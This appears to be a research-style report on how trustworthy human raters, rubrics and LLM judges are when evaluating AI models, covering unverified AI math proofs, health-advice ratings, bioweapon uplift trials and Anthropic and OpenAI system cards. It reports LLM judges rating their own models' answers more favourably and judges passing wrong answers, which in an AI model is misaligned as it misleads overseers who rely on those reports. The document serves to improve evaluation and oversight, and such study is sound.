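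Asking another model doesn't settle the matter. The mathematician in Information Age asked GPT-5.6 Sol about at least one of the high-profile results, and it called the result "a serious hallucination" and advised against citing it without a complete expert audit. Only someone who has worked through the proof can tell whether the model found a real error or would object to any surprising claim about a famous problem.

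### What a proof checker can settle

Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The result doesn't depend on whether anyone finds the proof readable or the surrounding text persuasive. A sign error that breaks a step would make the check fail, and so would the missing 1 in the equation that GPT-4 mishandled for William Hart.

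According to Infobae, about 42% of the main results have such a formal proof. A company representative cited by Fakti said that about half of the results had appeared without full verification. OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data and acknowledges that results without a formal proof may contain errors. Trust in more than half of the main results therefore still depends on people reading the arguments, and there are far more pages than qualified readers.

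Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement. Someone still has to check that this statement matches the paper's written claim. Suppose a paper claims to prove a fact about prime numbers, but the formal version accidentally covers only even primes greater than 2. There are no such numbers, so any claim about all of them is true, and Lean will accept the proof. A mathematician would have to read the definitions to notice the error. This is much less work than checking the whole proof, but it takes knowledge of the field.

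Lean also can't be used to check whether a result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, objected that "open" on the site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 had found existing work that Bloom had missed. The literature search was useful, and its answers could all have been correct even though the claim about the model was false.

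Similar doubts apply to some of the questions in the 2026 release. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of these questions, because they were so specific or went against what specialists expected. The mathematicians suspect that the model came up with the questions itself, and OpenAI did not answer when the magazine asked about this. A true theorem can be new only because nobody had asked the question, and proving it is then less impressive than solving a problem that people had worked on for years.

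Readers also need to know how often the model failed. OpenAI posed it roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also release the problems the model couldn't solve. Without them, mathematicians can't tell which kinds of problem it fails on, or whether its successes cluster where proofs are easiest to find. Dividing the 372 groups by 4,000, which gives about 9%, doesn't yield a success rate, because one group may cover several problems and OpenAI may have left out correct results it found uninteresting.

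A formal proof supports at most the claim that the stated theorem is true, and only once a specialist has confirmed that the formal statement matches the theorem. When a result has no formal proof, the model has produced a proposed proof, and the problem should not be called "solved" until someone has checked the proof.

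## What unverified ratings do to claims about safety

Developers also use ratings to argue that a model is safe to release. How a rater's mistake affects that argument depends on what the rater was asked to judge. If raters judge whether advice is safe for the person who asked, approving unsafe advice makes the model look safer than it is. But if they judge whether an answer would help someone cause harm, believing an answer that wouldn't work makes the model look more dangerous than it is.

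### Unsafe advice that raters accept

Suppose a model answers 1,000 health questions and 40 of the answers are unsafe. Raters who don't know the field flag only 10 of them and approve the rest, so the developer reports an unsafe rate of 1% instead of 4%. If people ask the model a million similar questions a week, users get 40,000 unsafe answers when the developer expects 10,000.

The next version of the model also gives 40 unsafe answers but writes them better, and raters approve 36 of them. The reported rate falls to 0.4%. The developer would reasonably but wrongly conclude that it had got rid of more than half of the unsafe answers.

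The raters in this example never reject a safe answer, but real raters do, perhaps because Answer A's warning about bleeding sounds alarming. Since 960 of the answers are safe, wrongly rejecting about 3% of them would offset the 30 unsafe answers that the raters missed, and the reported rate would roughly match the true one. If they wrongly rejected 5%, the reported rate would be 5.8%, above the true rate. These wrong rejections could do harm, because 48 of the 58 rejected answers would be safe, and a developer who trained the model to avoid answers like them might teach it to leave out warnings.

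Measuring the problem in real health advice would require specialists and lay people to rate the same answers. Chi and colleagues did something close to this for emotional support. Their lay raters often missed endorsement that trained raters had marked, though such endorsement isn't always harmful. In an older study by Shekar and colleagues, lay people trusted low-accuracy medical answers about as much as doctors' answers.

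Many medical evaluations have no lay raters. Kocaman, Kaya and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)*, argue that people without medical training may miss dangerous advice. That is plausible, but their study doesn't test it because only doctors rated the answers. The doctors compared GPT-4o with two medical models without knowing which model wrote each answer, and preferred the smaller medical model for its factuality, relevance and conciseness. John Snow Labs, which makes the medical models, ran the comparison. Even if the result is right, a preference doesn't show how many answers were unsafe.

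Counting errors requires an independent reference. In *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, Yang, Tian and colleagues (2026) had two physicians from the relevant specialty check the diagnosis in each of 47 real hospital records, with a senior colleague deciding when they disagreed. The two best of seven models, all from early 2025 or before, each matched the checked diagnosis in 30 cases and missed it in 17. The researchers could count these misses however convincing the models sounded, but the study had no lay raters who might have accepted them. The misses aren't an estimate of harmful health advice, since the models were reading doctors' notes rather than patients' questions, and a wrong diagnosis doesn't always lead to harm.

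### Raters who judge a danger

Developers also test whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. In some of these tests, a rater reads the model's answer and judges whether it would really help. An answer that sounds expert but wouldn't work is less dangerous than one that would.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 20 would really help and 80 are plausible but wrong. Four groups of raters mark the answers they consider helpful:

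| Raters | Helpful answers they recognise | Wrong answers they credit | Reported share of helpful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 20 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 20% |
| Easily impressed | 20 of 20 | 32 of 80 | 52% |
| Unable to recognise most real help | 5 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 5% |
| Prone to both mistakes | 10 of 20 | 10 of 80 | 20% |

If the developer relies on the easily impressed raters, it might needlessly block legitimate biology questions. If it relies on the raters who miss most real help, it might release the model without safeguards it needs. The last group gets the right total by luck. Half of the answers they marked are useless to an attacker, and they missed half of the dangerous ones, so a filter built from their verdicts would work badly.

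For any single model, overstating the danger is probably a less serious mistake than understating it, but it makes the next model harder to assess. If a new model gives 40 helpful answers instead of 20, the easily impressed raters will report 64% instead of 52%. Their score rises by less than a quarter even though the true danger has doubled.

Ratings of long written plans can also overstate how often the plans would work, even when the raters know the field. Suppose a plan has ten steps, each with an independent 90% chance of being right, and raters award a point for each correct step. The average score is 90%, but only about 35% of such plans have all ten steps right. People can repair a step that fails, so 35% may be too pessimistic, but only an experiment can show how often they succeed.

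### What novices could do in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks to work alone on five tasks that together model part of the work of making a virus. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use language models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had their safety filters switched off. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

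Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), and so did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). In a companion survey, subject experts and people with strong forecasting records had predicted 27% with AI and 12% without.

The trial had only nine successes in total, so it could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers calculated that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. After seeing how few people had finished, they combined the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have made success somewhat less likely or more than twice as likely.

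Other results suggest the models may have helped. More people in the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The result of 5.2% against 6.6% therefore doesn't prove that the models didn't help.

Still, a reader who had seen only the models' written test results would have expected more. The participants could use Gemini 2.5 models, among others. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six chemical and biological benchmarks with those of human experts. The model beat the experts on three and was plausibly level with them on the rest.

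Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may be unable to recognise a wrong or incomplete answer, or may not know what to ask next. The results for ordering materials fit this explanation. The models often recommended the wrong materials, and the AI group submitted its first requests sooner than the other group but was right about equally often. But the researchers didn't count how many wrong suggestions participants noticed and rejected, so the trial gives no false approval rate.

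There are other explanations. Written advice may be a poor way to learn manual skills, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Some participants may not have made full use of the models, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

The participants' opinions of the models also changed between the second and eighth weeks. People with AI came to think that it was helping them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. One likely reason is that the first group had seen the results of following the advice. A novice whose experiment fails learns that something was wrong, even if they could never have spotted the mistake by reading.

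The models in the trial are more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. More recent models score higher. According to *Section 2*, an outsider's notes on Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, mean scores in a virology trial ranged from 0.27 in the control group to 0.68 for the model working as an agent. Participants who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, down from 6.6 with an earlier model. But a single critical failure may be enough to stop a plan from working, and the scores don't show how many of these participants would have succeeded in a laboratory.

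### Who rated Anthropic's models in 2026

A developer usually publishes its safety tests in a *system card*, a report that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model, covers several tests that depended on human judgement.

In one of them, specialists in chemical and biological defence, virology and biosecurity tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model's help, an exercise known as *red teaming*. They then rated how much the model had helped, from 0 to 4, and how feasible the scenario was, from 0 to 3. Anthropic publishes the definition of every score. But the specialists were rating scenarios they had helped produce, so they may have mistaken their own contributions for the model's, or the reverse.

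Two of the chemistry specialists rated the model 3, comparable to a knowledgeable expert. A third rated it 0, meaning it offered nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search. The average is 2, which none of them gave. The third specialist may have been stricter, or may have chosen a subject the model is bad at. Anthropic deserves credit for reporting the disagreement but doesn't explain it. It also gives no agreement statistic, though a chart shows the individual ratings.

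In another exercise, five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, planned how to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the five teams included specialists in plant disease. Independent experts gave the specialist teams' plans slightly higher marks, but couldn't reliably tell which plans had come from specialists. Anthropic agrees with the organisers that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise.

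They may have, but graders who overlook subtle faults would have produced the same result. The specialists did notice a trade-off that the model hadn't flagged, so there was at least one difference for the graders to find. Anthropic's account of the exercise doesn't include the number of graders, how well they agreed, or whether anyone had tested their ability to find mistakes.

Anthropic found that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. Some of the model's figures were wrong by a factor of ten or more, and some turned out to be guesses. Such errors lower the real danger because they make a novice less likely to succeed, but a rater who overlooks them will give the plan too much credit and raise the reported danger.

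Anthropic judges that the model can't yet replace the rare experts needed to develop new kinds of weapon, partly because the model makes mistakes that take considerable expertise to catch. Only raters with that expertise can provide evidence of these mistakes, or notice when a later model stops making them. The ratings matter less for known weapons, because Anthropic already treats the model as able to help with those and applies safeguards accordingly.

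Automatic scoring can also make mistakes. Anthropic acknowledges that the scoring of one biology test may reject approaches that would work and pass some that wouldn't, and it intends to drop the test.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, lists only automated evaluations under its biological results. Anthropic says it may skip trials with human participants when a model doesn't advance the frontier, because they are unlikely to change its assessment. This is a sensible way to save specialists' time if the ratings of the earlier, stronger model were reliable.

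### What is known about OpenAI's graders

The evidence about OpenAI is older. Reed and colleagues checked how much detail three reports from spring 2025, including the one for OpenAI's o3, gave about their chemical and biological benchmarks. OpenAI at least partly met 8 of the 22 applicable reporting criteria for one set of long written answers, and 11 of 20 for another test with written answers.

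They also found that a test's format had hidden a model's improvement over its predecessor. On a multiple-choice virology test with one correct option per question, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. When the test's designers used a harder version that required models to find every correct option, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compares developers on whether they had measured *uplift*, which is how much a model's help improves people's performance. It lists a trial by Anthropic in which the consultancy Deloitte graded participants' written plans against a detailed rubric, but no trials by OpenAI or five other developers. Neither source covers OpenAI's 2026 system cards, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed, so OpenAI may well disclose more about its graders now.

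### What STREAM asks about graders

The criteria that Reed and colleagues applied come from McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, who propose a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. They consulted 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. When people grade a model's answers, a report should give the following details:

| Subject | Minimum | For full credit, also |
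|---|---|---|
| Graders | Their qualifications and any institutional affiliation | Their number and how the developer recruited them |
| Grading process | The content of the instructions, and whether grading was blind | The number of graders per answer, and the method for settling disagreements |
| Agreement | Whether it was high | A statistic such as Krippendorff's alpha |

If a language model does the grading, the report should name it and state whether anyone compared its grades with those of human experts or another automatic grader.

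This would tell readers much more than the phrase "expert-graded" does. But the criteria for human graders don't include how often the graders are wrong on answers with gold labels, which an agreement statistic can't show. A developer can also meet the criteria and still lose information. In an invented sample text in the standard, graders disagreed on 23% of the questions, discussed them, and left out 7% of the responses because they couldn't reach a consensus. Those responses were probably among the hardest to judge.

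STREAM's scope is also narrow. The first version covers benchmarks and isn't meant to cover red teaming or uplift trials, which produced most of the human ratings in Anthropic's September card. It assesses how well a developer reports a test, not how good the test was, so a developer could get full credit for disclosing that its graders had no relevant training and rarely agreed. This is deliberate, because the disclosure lets readers decide how much weight to give the result.

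### Reasons for withholding detail

Developers have good reasons not to publish everything. A test question or a model's answer could help an attacker. Published questions may also end up in training data, and a model can then score well through memorisation. Details of how a developer got the best performance out of a model may be commercially valuable. Reed and colleagues suggest these as likely reasons but don't quote developers giving them. Anthropic's public commitment to release key information about its evaluations does, however, exclude "sensitive details".

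McCaslin and colleagues note that companies often test models and write their reports under pressure to release, with several teams involved. The researchers tried to limit the extra work their criteria would require, and found that a few sentences are enough to meet many of them.

None of this is much of a reason to withhold all information about the graders. An attacker gains nothing from learning that five people with doctorates in microbiology graded the answers and that their alpha was 0.6. Names are more sensitive, and STREAM lets developers omit anything that could identify the graders. If another detail is too sensitive to print, the developer can show it to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include that body's statement in the report.

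### What a safety claim should state about its raters

Suppose a developer announces that its raters found no unsafe advice in 1,000 health answers. If those raters catch every unsafe answer, the true unsafe rate is very probably below 0.3%. If they catch only one in four, that upper limit rises to 1.2%. If nobody knows what share they catch, readers cannot calculate a limit from the result.

The developer should therefore state how many unsafe answers its raters missed when tested on similar answers with gold labels. For a test of dangerous capabilities, it should state how often the raters credited answers that wouldn't work and how often they overlooked ones that would. It should also say whether anyone tried the advice in practice or the raters only read it.

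Readers also need to know the raters' training in the field, the time and tools they had, whether they knew that a model had written the text, and whether they had helped to produce it themselves. If the raters disagreed, the spread of their verdicts is more useful than the average. If they couldn't judge some of the answers, the developer should say how many and explain how it counted them.

A better version of the announcement might read: "Three pharmacists with ten minutes per answer found no unsafe advice in 988 of 1,000 answers about drug interactions, and could not judge the other 12. In an earlier test they caught 45 of 50 unsafe answers." If all 12 unjudged answers are unsafe, the true rate of unsafe answers could be as high as about 1.5%, or slightly more, because a test on 50 answers gives only a rough estimate of how often the pharmacists miss unsafe advice.

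## Ways to obtain ratings that have been checked

If three pharmacists each spend ten minutes on each of 1,000 answers, they need 500 hours in total. Few developers will pay for that every time they test a model, so most remedies either reserve specialists' time for the answers that need it or use a cheaper substitute.

### Sending answers to a specialist

The simplest remedy is *routing*, which means sending any task that a rater skips or can't judge to someone who knows the field. In the example of 1,000 answers, raters had added a disclaimer note to 200. Specialists who re-rated all 200 without making mistakes would find 120 correct. Adding the 719 approvals among the other 800 answers gives a score of 83.9%, compared with 88.3% if the developer ignores the notes.

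*Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026), a review of LLM judges in healthcare, cites a study in which physicians took about ten minutes to evaluate one AI-written summary of patient records. At that pace, a physician would need about 33 hours to evaluate 200 answers.

*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) describes a method close to routing. Physicians marked language models' short answers to medical exam questions as correct or incorrect, or chose "abstain" if they lacked the expertise to judge. Two physicians rated five answers to each of 3,600 questions. If any of the five answers had no majority verdict, another physician rated all five.

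At first, 2,770 of the 18,000 answers had no majority, and the extra physician's ratings created one for 2,537 of these (91.6%). But when two physicians disagree, any verdict from a third creates a majority, whether it is right or wrong. The extra ratings also produced 120 new ties. These must be answers that only one of the first two physicians had judged and that the extra physician judged differently.

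Physicians abstained more often on harder questions, with the median abstention rate rising from 2.7% on the easiest to 13.7% on the hardest. On the hardest questions, the middle half of physicians abstained between 7% and 41% of the time, so the number of answers that need a second specialist depends heavily on who rates them first.

Routing also requires real specialists. Crowd workers who called themselves English language experts did no better than other crowd workers on a question about grammar. A developer can look up a doctor's licence in a public register, but this doesn't show who did the rating or how carefully. Control questions test the rating itself. Lasik and colleagues excluded one expert whose answers to their control questions differed from the others', and the remaining five agreed almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.921). A lone dissenter can be right, though, so control questions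 work best when they have gold labels.

### Re-rating a random sample

Specialists can correct the score without re-rating all 200 answers. If they re-rate 50, chosen at random, and find 30 correct, the developer can count 60% of the 200 as correct. This gives the same total of 83.9% and takes about eight hours instead of 33.

A different sample of 50 answers might have given a different result. The 95% margin of error on the 60% is about 12 points either way, after adjusting for the sample covering a quarter of the group. The group makes up a fifth of all answers, so the margin on the total is about 2.4 points either way, a range of 81.5% to 86.3%.

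The true figure of 81% is just outside this range, and re-rating more of the 200 wouldn't fix that. The remaining gap of 2.9 points comes from the 800 answers without notes, where raters approved 35 wrong answers and rejected 6 correct ones. Of these 41 mistakes, 34 are in the 100 specialised answers in that group. If specialists re-rated those 100 as well, the score would fall to 81.7%. Developers should therefore consider an answer's subject, as well as whether it has a note, when choosing which answers to check.

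The general method for this kind of correction is *prediction-powered inference*. As *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) explains, a small sample with gold labels shows how far the cheap labels are off, and the researcher adjusts the overall result accordingly. For an approval rate, this means

estimate = average of all cheap ratings + average of (gold label − cheap rating) in the sample

where an approval or a correct answer counts as 1 and anything else as 0. Suppose specialists check 100 of the 800 answers without notes, and find five false approvals and one wrong rejection. The correction is −4 points, so the score for these 800 falls from 89.9% to 85.9%, close to the true 86.3%. Its margin of error is about 4 points. If the developer had ignored the raters and used only the 100 gold labels, it would have been about 6.

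The raters' verdicts help here because most of them are right. For the 200 answers with notes, the same formula would increase the margin of error from about 12 points to 13, because the raters approved 70% of the wrong answers and their verdicts add more noise than information. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this problem by giving the raters' verdicts an adjustable weight, λ. When the verdicts are useless, λ should be close to zero, so that the developer's estimate uses only the specialists' sample.

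In a case study in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), an LLM judge's scores were off by about 13 points. Prediction-powered inference corrected for this bias and gave confidence intervals 16% to 20% narrower than those from gold labels alone. Matching that width with gold labels alone would take roughly 1.4 to 1.6 times as many of them. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for how many gold labels a study needs, and warns that researchers who plan as if cheap labels were as good as gold labels will collect too few gold labels.

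Correcting the overall score doesn't correct the individual ratings. After re-rating 50 of the 200 answers, the developer knows that about 60 of the other 150 are probably wrong, but not which ones. That is enough to report a model's accuracy, but a developer who wants to train on the ratings would still have to send the other 150 to specialists or leave them out.

### Separate questions for style and content

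A split form, on which a generalist rates the style and a pharmacist rates the content, gives separate scores that can favour different models. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on the care of patients with cancer of the upper throat. On treatment questions, Baichuan-M2-32B scored higher than GPT-5.1 for using the evidence in the patient's records (90.6 against 82.6 out of 100), but lower for the quality of the treatment decision (69.3 against 94.3).

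It can be hard to tell which questions a generalist can answer. In the study by Lasik and colleagues, a senior physician reviewed 74 cases in which experts and an LLM judge had disagreed. Some answers contained medical terms that don't exist, including mixtures of Polish and English, and others misused real terms. A generalist would probably take an invented term for one they hadn't learned, so terminology belongs in the pharmacist's half of the form, even though it looks like a matter of language.

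A split form takes more work than a single rating because two people have to read each answer, and the pharmacist saves only the time needed to rate the layout. Good writing may still influence the pharmacist. None of these studies compared a split form with an ordinary one, so they don't show how many false approvals a split form would prevent.

### HealthBench and its rubrics

Specialists can also write a *rubric*, a list of specific criteria, before anyone rates an answer. For the warfarin question, a rubric could award points for a warning about bleeding and deduct points for recommending ibuprofen. Rater 52 could have applied both criteria without knowing anything about warfarin.

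OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, applies this idea on a large scale. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. It contains 5,000 realistic health conversations and 48,562 criteria. A language model, GPT-4.1, decides whether an answer meets each criterion.

OpenAI found that GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with one another, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising met and unmet criteria and has a maximum of 1. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the comparison on a sample of 3,000 answers and got 0.707.

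The physicians often disagreed. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on criteria that apply to many conversations. In most cases two physicians judged whether an answer met a criterion, and physicians disagreed in 22.5% of all cases. Overall they answered "met" 77% of the time. Two people answering at random at that rate would disagree about 35% of the time, so the physicians agreed more often than chance would predict, but not by a wide margin.

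Most of the variation in verdicts depended on the particular case. Differences in how strict physicians were accounted for 2.4% of it, and the choice of criterion for 15.8%. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, but genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Writing fuller questions might therefore reduce disagreement, but only slightly, because missing information explained about 3% of the variation.

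Borgohain and Mariathas also found no sign that physicians disagreed less when grading cases in their own specialty. However, they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had graded, and they consider the test too weak to rule out an effect, so the result doesn't show that careful routing is unnecessary.

### Errors that the rubric doesn't cover

In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether rubrics catch medical errors. They took answers by OpenAI's o3 to questions from HealthBench and two other benchmarks, and had another model insert one error into a copy of each, such as a wrong dose, an invented study or a treatment unsafe for the patient. Twelve reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, read a sample of the HealthBench pairs. In 80.3% of their reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or the patient's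 care.

The researchers then scored both versions with the benchmark's own rubric, and the most common result was a tie. Counting ties as half, the original scored higher than the version with the error in a 0.599 share of HealthBench comparisons, where 0.5 would mean that the scores didn't distinguish the two. The original scored higher in most comparisons for only three of 13 types of error.

Rubrics caught dosing errors less often than most other errors, although the clinical reviewers agreed that dosing errors mattered. A rubric writer can foresee that an answer might recommend ibuprofen to a patient on warfarin, but would find it much harder to foresee an answer that correctly advises against ibuprofen and then recommends ten times the safe dose of paracetamol.

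These errors were artificial, and nobody had checked the original answers for errors. Models may make different mistakes in practice, perhaps including more of the kind that physicians expect. But the study shows that an answer can contain a serious error without losing points.

More specific criteria help when they cover the fact that the answer gets wrong. In a separate test, Farrow and colleagues removed the criteria about specific facts from a set of detailed rubrics, and the share of ties on the most difficult false answers rose from 3.6% to 39%. They also added a criterion for each type of error to HealthBench questions. The grader then caught 90.6% of the invented evidence and 61.8% of the treatment errors. But the researchers had specified which types of error to look for, and the grader often flagged real studies as invented, especially ones published after its training data ended.

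Newer benchmarks have changed the design without solving this problem. *HealthBench Professional* uses tasks that clinicians brought to ChatGPT in their work, and at least three physicians wrote and reviewed the criteria for each task. That should improve the criteria, but the set that Farrow and colleagues tested has only about two per question, compared with 11 in HealthBench. *HealthBench Professional* scores barely differed between the original answers and those with errors.

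*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave each of 2,500 Chinese cases exactly 30 criteria. When physicians answered 285 of the cases, other physicians judged that their answers met only 34% of the criteria. A low score doesn't necessarily mean that an answer is unsafe, since a physician may give sound advice without covering all 30 criteria. All criteria have equal weight, so a safety warning counts no more than a point about communication. The researchers acknowledge that this can't replace a full safety audit. Building the benchmark took 141 physicians.

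*GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench for not formally linking its criteria to medical evidence, which leaves it unclear whether a "correct" answer follows authoritative guidelines. *GAPS* proposes generating criteria automatically from those guidelines. The criticism comes from a competing benchmark, but it is reasonable because physicians who write criteria from experience can share an outdated belief.

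### Reference answers

A *reference answer* is quicker to produce than a rubric. The rater, or an LLM judge, compares each new answer with one that specialists have approved. Zhao, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases*, had three specialists rate answers to 25 questions about rare diseases of the lymphatic system. GPT-4's answers got the highest marks, averaging 4.77 out of 5, so the researchers used them as references for judging six other models. LLM judges' scores correlated more closely with the specialists' scores when the judges had a reference. GPT-4 had the highest correlation of the judges with references, at 0.758.

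Reusing specialists' work this way takes little of their time, since they had to approve only 25 references. But a correct answer that differs from the reference may lose marks, and any mistake in the reference becomes part of the standard. GPT-4 was also comparing answers with its own answers, which may have made the task easier.

### Critiques, debate and other AI help

A language model can also help a person find mistakes. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example, OpenAI's CriticGPT, which was based on GPT-4 and pointed out faults in computer code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred critiques written by models to those written by humans 63% of the time. But the models also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with a model caught about as many bugs as the model did alone, and reported fewer imaginary ones.

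In *debate*, two models argue for different answers and a person decides between them. Khan and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. After a debate, people chose the correct one of two answers 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. The debaters could quote the story, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. The warfarin question has no such text. Also, one of the two answers in the study was always right, while a chatbot's two answers can both be wrong.

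More recent results suggest that the kind of help matters. Jain and colleagues (2025) found that an AI assistant made people more accurate at fact-checking, but that they relied on it too much when it displayed its own verdict, explanation and confidence. When they saw only search results and evidence, their trust was better placed. Help can mislead trained people too. For example, specialists from a neighbouring field were more likely than specialists in the field to give up their own verdicts for those of an LLM judge.

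Flags on doubtful claims helped the raters (mostly language models) in Zhu and colleagues' 2026 study, but flags are less useful if many of them are false alarms. Farrow and colleagues had a model check claims against search results in 380 pairs of answers that the rubrics had scored equally despite an inserted error in one. The model flagged the inserted error in about 78% of the pairs, but it also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers. Some of those warnings may have been justified, but a rater who sees warnings on more than half of all answers may start to ignore them.

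AI help can save a lot of time. In one study described by Genovese and colleagues, evaluating answers to medical questions took about 35 minutes with a model's help, compared with six hours for a clinician. The model also flagged errors that the human reviewers had missed, such as an answer about asthma that included medicines that don't treat it. The comparison involved a single reviewer and 94 sets of questions and answers, so the time saved may not be typical.

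### Language models in place of specialists

LLM judges save even more time because nobody has to read the answers. In the study where physicians took ten minutes to evaluate a summary, a model took 22 seconds.

Several studies have compared such judges with specialists. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists chose the better of two answers to questions in their field. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (Collaco, Wood and colleagues, 2026) used 1,285 exchanges between Mayo Clinic patients and a chatbot that answers questions about surgery. The German and Polish studies described above tested judges on exam questions.

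| Study | Specialists | Agreement with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach* | Dietitians | 68% of choices |
| *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach* | Clinical psychologists | 64% of choices |
| Philipp and colleagues | German physicians | Kappa 0.694 (best of nine judges) |
| Lasik and colleagues | Polish medical experts | Kappa 0.649 |
| Collaco and colleagues | Mayo Clinic physicians | Kappa 0.852 |

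The first two results, from 2024, are poor, since random choices would match the specialists' half the time. The German result is much better. A single physician's agreement with the majority of the other nine was 0.709 on average, hardly more than that of the best judge, Gemini 3 Flash. Combining five judges raised agreement by only 0.001, probably because they tended to make the same mistakes.

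The Mayo Clinic judge had the advantage of access to approved clinical guidance, but it still passed 35 of the 357 responses that physicians had classed as incorrect, a false approval rate of 9.8%. The researchers examined why the judge had rejected some good answers but did not review the 35 it wrongly passed, which could do more harm.

The judge and the chatbot also ran on the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which may have made the judge more lenient. In the German study, four of five models rated their own answers more favourably than unrelated models did, by 8 to 16 percentage points.

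The Polish judge accepted 270 of 743 answers, while the experts accepted 220. Together with the kappa, these totals imply that the judge accepted about 83 (16%) of the 523 answers that the experts had marked wrong. Lasik and colleagues found that it relied heavily on overlap with the reference answer and often missed errors in additional content. A well-organised answer that contains the expected phrase can therefore get a high mark despite a mistake in the next sentence.

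LLM judges can catch some convincing mistakes. In another study that Genovese and colleagues describe, five older models judged 35 medical answers that researchers had deliberately made wrong but plausible, and flagged almost all of them. The models were much worse at detecting omissions. On average, they agreed with clinicians 68% of the time about missing content, compared with 98% of the time about whether an answer matched the scientific consensus.

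AI judges also rarely abstain when they can't determine whether an answer is correct. Seven of the nine in the German study abstained on at most 0.51% of answers. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, two of the most accurate, never abstained in 19,000 answers. The two smallest models abstained more often, but not consistently more on harder questions. A developer therefore can't rely on abstentions to identify the answers that need a specialist. One alternative is to use the judge's confidence to decide whether to accept its rating or a human's. Jain and colleagues found that combining human and AI ratings in this way gave more accurate results than either alone.
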